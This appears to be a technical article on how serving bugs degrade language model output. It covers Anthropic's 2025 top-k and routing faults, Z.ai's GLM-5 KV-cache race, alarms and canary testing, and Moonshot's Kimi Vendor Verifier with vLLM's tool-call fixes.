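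Anthropic gives no numerical example, but a hypothetical one shows how a token could be dropped. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation finds the maximum probability in FP32 and gets 0.4010. Another then keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least 0.4010, so it drops the most likely token.

Anthropic's engineers put in a workaround for a problem at temperature zero. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the XLA compiler's conversion to FP32, which was documented behaviour, not a bug. They rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

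The workaround had also been hiding another fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which returns the k largest numbers in a list. The approximation is allowed to miss some of the least probable tokens, which hardly affects the output. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the first is lost, the sampler will pick the second 60 per cent of the time.

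The same code gave correct results on a CPU. On TPUs, the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. To see the fault, a tester would have had to try the affected batch sizes on the production chips with the production settings. The fault was in the compiler's implementation of top-k, so a proof that the sampling code computes the right function would not have caught it.

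Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed. It also rolled back the new sampling code on Sonnet 4, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug there.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then gave new versions to a small group of users first. None of this exposed the bugs. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so one wrong token may not change the final answer.

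A fault is also harder to detect with a test when it affects a smaller share of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. By the formula of Zhuang and colleagues, a test would need about 306,000 questions to detect that reliably at a flip rate of 10 per cent. If 16 per cent are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 770 questions are enough. Even then, the questions have to pass through the same routing as users' requests, because a benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server will not detect the fault.

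Diagnosis was harder because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which looked routine.

The company promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

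A second round of complaints in 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes them to three product changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning from the conversation, and an instruction to write less. The company's API, through which developers call the models directly, was not affected. All three changes altered the requests that the product sent to the model. Monitoring the inference engine alone would probably have missed them, because the engine was correctly processing the prompts it received.

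### GLM-5 and the memory that came free too soon

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, is a Chinese company whose GLM-5 model has 744 billion parameters. Many of its customers use the model for coding agents, which read and edit software over many steps and so send very long prompts. Some developers reported garbled text, endless repetition and rare characters. Z.ai told developers in an email that it had reproduced the problems, which appeared "especially under heavy workloads". Part of the email appears in hallucinated's *GLM-5*, a page of news about the model. Z.ai explained the causes in an April 2026 blog post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*.

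According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the post, Z.ai's engineers could not at first reproduce the faults on their own machines. They succeeded after imitating the live system by raising the load and changing the ratio of prefill servers to decode servers. Large operators often run the two phases on separate servers so that long prompts don't delay replies in progress.

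According to NVIDIA's *SGLang Details*, the decode server reserves memory for a request's KV cache. The prefill server processes the prompt and writes the keys and values directly into that memory over the network, while the decode server keeps checking whether they have all arrived.

A request that ends early can corrupt another request's reply. Suppose request A stops while its keys and values are still being transferred to the decode server. The server frees A's memory and gives it to request B. B's cache arrives, then a late write from A overwrites part of it, and the server generates B's reply from a mixture of the two. On a lightly loaded machine, transfers finish quickly and freed memory can stay unused for a while, so the late write usually does no harm.

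Z.ai's repair makes the decode server wait before it reuses memory from a request that has ended. The decode server notifies the prefill server, which confirms that the memory is safe to reuse only if its own writes have not started or have finished. The engineers found a second timing fault. Computation could start before stored cache entries had fully loaded back onto the GPU, so they made it wait for the data. TraeAI's *GLM-5*, which summarises a Chinese press article about the post, gives the same two causes. The failure rates it reports contradict one another, so they don't show how many users saw bad output. It also puts Z.ai's traffic at hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day, and at that volume a fault in one call per million would spoil hundreds of replies daily.

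### Acceptance statistics as an alarm

Z.ai used numbers that speculative decoding already produces to help find faulty replies. *LUMEN* (2026) explains that when the full model checks the drafted tokens, it keeps those before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The acceptance length measures how many tokens each check yields.

In Z.ai's data, garbled text and rare characters came with a low acceptance length. When the cache is corrupt, the full model's predictions no longer match the draft, so the full model rejects almost all the drafted tokens. Repetition came with very high acceptance, since even a small draft model can predict the next word of a loop. Z.ai therefore set its engine to stop a reply if the acceptance length was below 1.4 after more than 128 tokens, or if the share of accepted tokens exceeded 0.96.

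The method adds almost no overhead and doesn't require anyone to read the user's text, but its thresholds suit only one model and one engine. *GLM-5*, dimensionstp's Korean review of the model's technical report, gives a normal acceptance length of 2.76, so the 1.4 threshold is about half the usual value. For the later GLM-5.2, LMSYS Org (2026) reports lengths that often exceed 5, so a corrupt cache could cut them to 2 without setting off the alarm. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* adds that engines calculate acceptance rates differently, so an operator who changes engines has to measure the normal range again.

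Healthy replies can cross the thresholds too. An agent that copies a long file without changes is easy to predict, and its acceptance rate may well exceed 0.96, while a list of random passwords is almost impossible to predict. Stopping a healthy reply creates a real failure for the user, so an operator should first run the alarm without letting it stop replies, and count how often it fires on versions known to be sound.

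Speculative decoding can also corrupt replies. In a batch, the engine accepts a different number of drafted tokens for each reply, so the rows differ in length and the engine has to realign the tokens, position numbers and caches. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found published implementations that did this incorrectly, and ROUGE, a score based on shared words, did not reveal the errors.

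The paper describes a simple way to locate a suspected error. A tester generates replies greedily with and without speculative decoding, then measures how many replies match completely and how much of each reply matches. If few replies match completely but most of the text does, the cache is gradually becoming misaligned. If both figures are low, the position numbers are wrong. A few mismatches are no cause for alarm, since even repaired implementations matched completely on only 90.8 to 97.3 per cent of replies.

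### Releasing a change in stages

Operators limit the damage from faults that tests miss by first sending a small share of traffic, called the canary group, to the new version. They increase the share in steps as long as the results match those of the old version, and send the traffic back to the old version if they don't. Operators should assign conversations at random to the canary group or a comparison group on the old version, and run both groups at the same time on the same type of chip. Otherwise a difference in results may come from the time of day or the kind of user rather than the new version.

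How quickly a canary group reveals a fault depends on how often the alarm fires on healthy replies. For example, a service with a million requests a day might send 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, to a new version that spoils 4 replies in 10,000. If the old version never produces the symptom, as with logits that are not finite numbers, there is a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one case on the first day.

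Repetition faults are harder to detect, because healthy models also loop. If the alarm fires on 30 of every 10,000 replies from the old version and 34 from the new one, the canary group needs about 168,000 requests to detect the difference reliably. That takes 17 days at 1 per cent of traffic and less than two days at 10 per cent, with about the same total exposure for users. Sticky routing increases the number of requests needed, since many requests from one conversation carry less information than the same number from separate ones.

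A canary server also needs a full load. If the operator sends 1 per cent of requests to 5 per cent of the servers, each one runs small batches and has memory to spare. Z.ai's engineers saw no faults under those conditions. Configuration and routing changes need the same gradual rollout as software releases. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before a change in load balancing made it much worse.

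### Testing the servers that users reach

Continuous evaluation sends questions with known answers around the clock through the same endpoint as users' requests, so the test prompts pass through the real router and share batches with real traffic. Recording which server, chip and software version produced each answer lets the operator compare servers and spot a misconfigured group even if the overall average barely moves.

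Sending test prompts to the live service works better for faults that affect many requests than for rare ones. With 1,000 test prompts a day, a fault that affects 4 in 10,000 requests has a 33 per cent chance of appearing on any one day and a 95 per cent chance of appearing within about a week. The prompts also have to resemble what users send. School mathematics problems of a hundred tokens would be unlikely to expose the GLM-5 faults, which appeared in complex coding-agent tasks. Before release, an operator can also repeat the comparison from the fuzzing experiment by running the same problems first alone and then during heavy, varied traffic that includes cancelled requests.

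### Alarms on characters and repetition

A character alarm counts replies that contain a script absent from the prompt, such as Thai in answer to an English question. It would have caught the stray characters from Anthropic's second bug but not the syntax errors in code, which use ordinary characters.

An alarm for foreign characters also flags good replies, because users ask for translations and look up names. Suppose it flags 1 in 1,000 healthy replies, and a fault adds 4 flagged replies per 10,000. Over a million requests, the count rises from about 1,000 to 1,400, far more than chance would produce, so the total is useful for detecting the fault. But only 29 per cent of the flagged replies are faulty, so an engine that stopped every flagged reply would cut off about 1,000 good replies along with the 400 faulty ones.

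The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Jeanchallet reported in *Chinese characters show up in french output* that GLM-4.7 put Chinese characters into a French answer, including "S茅par茅s" for "Séparés". The two bytes that stand for é in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stand for 茅 in the Chinese encoding GBK. So a program may have misread the bytes, or the model may have learned the misspelling from damaged training text, and neither would be a kernel fault. Another fragment in the same answer doesn't fit this encoding explanation.

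Repetition detectors of the kind described earlier catch only the most obvious corruption. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports the effects of flipping single bits in stored keys and values. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Replies after such flips collapsed into repetition, which a simple count or a perplexity threshold can catch. Flipping a low bit of the fraction might change 0.5 to 0.53. The replies then stayed fluent and on topic, but one gave "Oxygen" where the original had "Helium". An alarm based on the form of the text would not detect that error, and most users would not notice it.

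### What privacy rules leave visible

Privacy restrictions often prevent engineers from seeing the prompt and reply behind an alarm. Anthropic's rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and the company says this made the bugs harder to reproduce. Jeanchallet could not share the French conversation for privacy reasons and could not reproduce the mixture of characters, so the developers had little to work with.

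The server can compute the measurements itself and pass on only numbers: the length of the reply, whether it reached the limit, the repetition score, the acceptance length and the count of unexpected characters, together with the chip, software version and batch size. Engineers can then find, for example, that all the long loops come from one type of GPU. To repair the fault, they usually still need a prompt that triggers it, which has to come from users who choose to send one or from synthetic traffic like Z.ai's.

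User complaints alone are a poor measure of faults. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. They are more useful if the operator records which server handled each conversation and compares the complaint rate before and after every change. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the output is correct, since a user who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain.

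People outside the company can seldom tell what went wrong. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but its weights are not public, so outsiders cannot run a check like the one by Karvonen and colleagues. Many incident notices give no cause. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) said on 27 October that the company was investigating a problem with that model, but did not make clear whether the replies had become worse or only slower. A week later, outages.live's *DeepInfra* (2026) recorded that the hosting company DeepInfra had reported reduced quality for a large Qwen3.5 model and was still investigating.

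## Which implementation counts as the reference

An outsider who suspects that DeepInfra's Qwen model has got worse needs a correct version to compare it with, as does anyone running other tests in this field. The candidates are the developer's own service, the published weights run in a plain library, a run at higher precision, and the code the developer used for training.

### Four candidates

The maker's own service is the version the maker tuned, and anyone can send it prompts without owning a GPU. However, it seldom returns full logits, and the maker can change it without notice. It is also an optimised version. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Anthropic's three overlapping bugs all affected its own servers.

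Running published weights in a library such as Transformers gives everyone the same starting point and lets them see every logit. The weights also remain available after the developer stops serving the model. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* (2026) reports that Moonshot plans to stop serving its K2 models at the end of December 2026. But the library's code can be wrong, and two versions of Transformers had the Gemma 4 padding fault. The library may also be too slow for the largest models. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.6* recommends vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers for running that model and doesn't list Transformers.

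Kernel tests usually use a higher-precision run as the reference, as Wu and Xu do in their comparison of attention kernels. However, this assumes that higher precision brings the output closer to that of the model as trained.

In theory, the training code is the best reference, because training fits the weights to that code, including its mistakes. If the training software rotated vectors by the wrong angle, the weights would have adapted to that angle, and a kernel that followed the published formula would give worse replies. But few developers publish their training code. Engineers can avoid the problem by training and serving with the same software. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a draft model for speculative decoding whose developers trained it with vLLM so that training and inference would give the same numbers.

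The best reference depends on what has changed. If only one kernel was replaced, the reference can be the same engine with the old kernel, since everything else stays equal. Someone choosing between hosts wants to know whether a host's replies are as good as those from the model's maker, which also depends on how each service formats prompts and parses replies.

### Models trained for low precision

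Some developers now train a model to run at 4 bits, a method called quantisation-aware training. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the model's output with rounded weights. Training therefore adjusts the weights to compensate for the errors that rounding causes.

Suppose a tiny model adds two weights, the right total is 0.80, and the 4-bit format can store only multiples of 0.1. Training might end with full-precision copies of the weights at 0.37 and 0.41. Both round to 0.4, so the 4-bit model returns exactly 0.80. The full-precision copies add up to 0.78, so the full-precision model is less accurate than the 4-bit one.

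Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model trained this way in its later stages, with weights stored as 4-bit whole numbers. Moonshot calls the speed-up "lossless", a term that can only refer to quality here. Kimi K3 uses MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which small blocks of weights share a scale. As with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the published 4-bit weights of these models are the originals, and converting them to FP32 would only store the same values with more digits.

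More precise arithmetic can still help. A kernel that reads the stored 0.4 and sums the products in FP32 makes smaller rounding errors without changing any weight. Activations are a harder case because Moonshot trained K3 with 8-bit activations, while vLLM (2026) lists kernels for AMD chips with both 8-bit and 16-bit activations. A tester who used the 16-bit kernel as the reference would count the 8-bit kernel's differences as errors, although the 8-bit kernel is closer to what Moonshot trained.

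When a developer releases a model in low precision, hosts also don't decide how to convert its weights. The hosting company Baseten often starts by converting a new model's weights to a 4-bit format that suits NVIDIA's chips. But for Kimi K3, Baseten used the published weights directly, according to its article *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*.

### First versions that were wrong

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, users complained that its quality varied between cloud providers. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* quotes Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle, who blamed "needing to stabilize implementations" and expected public versions to take several days to improve. Meta had an interest in this explanation, because critics were accusing it of training on test questions. Digits, an accounting software company that uses such models, first ranked Llama 4 Scout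 below the older Llama 3.3 70B in its tests. It later attributed the result to third-party serving software, based on discussions at conferences, which are weaker evidence than a test of its own.

The design gave implementers many chances to make mistakes. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Scout alternates between layers with rotary positions and layers with no position information, and it rescales attention scores at inference time to handle long inputs. vLLM's developers reported in their Llama 4 release notes that they had checked accuracy against Meta's official figures, but a check on one engine doesn't cover every host's version and settings.

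A model developer's own code can be wrong too. In November 2025 DeepSeek corrected the demonstration code for its V3.2-Exp model. One component had paired the numbers in each vector in the wrong pattern when applying rotary position embeddings, much as vLLM's GPT-J kernel had. A new engine would have had to reproduce the error to pass a test against the old code.

Moonshot and the vLLM project tried to prevent such problems with Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026 and published the weights later that month. vLLM's developers had proposed the delay so that they could test against the final weights, tokenizer and prompt-formatting rules. In the meantime, hosts approved by both teams ran the release candidate.

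### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI started comparing hosts after users reported that Kimi K2 handled tool calls less accurately on some services than on others. After K2 Thinking's release, users also reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to wrong sampling settings. The company fixed this in its own service by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. It still found a large gap between its own service and a third party's on another benchmark, LiveBenchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

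The company released the current test suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with K2.6. It has six checks.

| Check | What it should expose | Score of Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Hosts that don't enforce the sampling settings | Every probe must pass |
| OCRBench, about five minutes | Gross faults in image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Wrong preprocessing of images | 78.8 |
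| AIME 2025, 32 answers per problem | KV cache bugs and quantisation damage in long replies | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Serves as the reference |
| SWE-bench | Faults in long programming tasks | Not published |

*Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, from the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, describes the parameter check. The program sends a trivial prompt with a default value for each of five settings, which the host must accept, and then with a wrong value for each, which the host must reject.

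The AIME check reduces the noise of a single run by collecting 960 answers to 30 problems. Chance moves the average by only about 0.4 points, so a two-point loss on those problems would be noticeable. The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot doesn't publish the SWE-bench check, because it depends on a sandbox.

The tool-call check sends 4,000 requests to the host and compares each result with the one from Moonshot's service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* defines two scores. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one:

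F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host also made. If the official service calls a tool on 1,274 requests, the host on 1,325, and both on 1,086, then precision is 82.0 per cent, recall is 85.2 per cent, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 83.6 per cent. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts and their types. Neither F1 nor schema accuracy shows whether the arguments make sense.

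Moonshot also compared repeated runs of its own service with each other. Because the models sample at random, the runs agreed on average only 76 per cent of the time for K2 Thinking and 84 per cent for the earlier K2 0905. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 73 and 80 per cent respectively. The table shows some of its results from 15 November 2025.

| Host or engine | K2 0905, F1 | K2 0905, schema | K2 Thinking, F1 | K2 Thinking, schema |
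|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | reference | 100% | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% | 73% or more | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% | 73% or more | 86.9% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 76.0% | 73% or more | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 80% or more | 73.1% | 73% or more | 95.5% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72.0% | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
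| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |

The useful range of F1 scores for K2 Thinking is narrower than it looks. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a host that called one every time would score 66 per cent. Chutes, which called one on 3,657 requests, scored little better. The pass mark is also lenient. A host that matched the official service but lost one call in twenty at random would still pass, with its F1 falling from 76 to about 74 per cent.

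Hosts still use the verifier for newer models. NVIDIA's model card for K2.5, *moonshotai kimi k2 5*, cites it. Baseten made it an early milestone for K3 and reran it after later optimisations to check for new bugs. In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). vLLM supports K3.1 Pro with a KV cache that stores its main entries in FP8 or in a 4-bit format. Hosts can therefore still choose a precision that affects the output, even if they leave the weights unchanged.

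### How vLLM traced K2's failed tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a contributor ran the tool-call check on Kimi K2 0905 with vLLM 0.11.0. Only 218 calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The contributor found three causes, all of them in the software around the model.

The most damaging fault cut off the end of every prompt. A chat template turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and Kimi's template has an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. The contributor found the fault by building the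 prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which fixed most of the failures.

Another fault affected earlier messages with no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing an empty item, and the template printed that list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

The third fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that reads the model's replies. Kimi labels each tool call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2", and the parser split this at the full stop to find the tool's name. If the conversation contained identifiers in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". The parser then found no full stop, raised an error and discarded a valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids this problem by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

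| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the repairs | vLLM after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that passed the schema check | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls that failed it | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The article's text gives slightly different final figures, 971 successes and 316 failures. After the repairs, F1 was 83.57 per cent, about the same as when the official service was compared with itself, so this measure showed nothing left to repair.

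Some of the 318 remaining failures occurred because the model called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only tokens that fit the tools on offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official 100 per cent therefore measures the model and the Enforcer together, and a host could run the published weights correctly and still score well below it. Moonshot advises hosts to add a similar component and to rename the identifiers.

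### Finding the layer at fault

A failed comparison shows that the output differs from the reference but doesn't identify the cause. Someone who saw vLLM's first result might have blamed a kernel or low precision, but neither was involved. Conversely, in Kübler and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model looked badly degraded, but the engine was probably at fault.

Baseten's engineers say that most quality problems come from the front end, the code that formats prompts and parses replies, rather than from quantisation. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* gives examples from Kimi K2.5. Some client programs sent an empty reasoning field, which the template wrote into the prompt as the word "none". In about one request in a hundred, the model stopped in the middle of its reasoning without calling the tool it needed. During the launch rush, a misconfigured gateway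 marked empty replies as successful, so client programs didn't retry. Both companies sell hosting and benefit if customers worry less about quantisation, but vLLM's investigation supports their point for tool calls.

A tester can locate the fault by comparing the two versions one stage at a time. If they turn the same conversation into different token IDs, the fault is in the formatting. If the token IDs agree, the tester can feed them to both versions and compare the logits, which tests the kernels and the weights. If the logits agree too, the tester can give the same raw reply to both parsers. The maker's service rarely exposes its token IDs, but many services report how many tokens a prompt contained. The missing marker in vLLM's prompts would have made this count a few tokens too low.

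Sometimes the test is at fault. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, reports that one of the company's K3 set-ups passed 42 of 44 tool-call cases. It failed the other two because the model filled in an optional argument that the test expected it to leave out.

Kimi K3 replaces the text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly and treats anything a user types as ordinary text. This prevents some formatting errors, but tool calls can still fail. According to *Kimi K3*, vLLM's guide to running the model, K3 occasionally writes calls in a form that its own parser doesn't expect, so operators should check each call and retry if it fails.

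### Objections to the verifier

Moonshot AI ranks hosts that compete with its own service. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose providers and also promotes the official service's tool calling. No host can beat the reference, because the trigger score measures only agreement with it. Umans adds that AI companies often share revenue with selected hosts at launch, so a maker may also have a financial stake in how some rivals rank.

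The published results don't look rigged, though. Several competitors matched Moonshot's 100 per cent schema accuracy, and the company has released its scoring code and half of the test requests, so a host that disputes its score can run much of the test itself. The parameter check is more questionable. Fireworks uses Moonshot's recommended sampling settings by default but lets customers change them, and a host with that policy would fail the check even if its output at the recommended settings were perfect.

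A dishonest host could also recognise the test and send those requests to better servers. The parameter check always sends the same short prompt, "Say 'OK' and nothing else." Half of the tool-call requests are also public, and keeping the other half private helps only if the host can't identify the tester another way. Moonshot reached many of the hosts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests from many customers, which makes a tester harder to spot. Methods such as DiFR can check the replies that ordinary users receive, but they need the weights and a known random seed.

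Finally, a fixed test suite becomes less useful as new models are released. The AIME 2025 problems are public, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, and a model that remembers an answer can get it right despite a damaged cache. According to Fireworks, the tool-call test runs only with the model's reasoning switched off. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, states that K3 always reasons before it answers, so the old reference answers can't be used for it. Client programs are also supposed to send K3's earlier reasoning back with every new message, and Moonshot warns that the output may become highly unstable if they don't. A test that sends only single requests would miss that fault, because it appears only from the second turn of a conversation.
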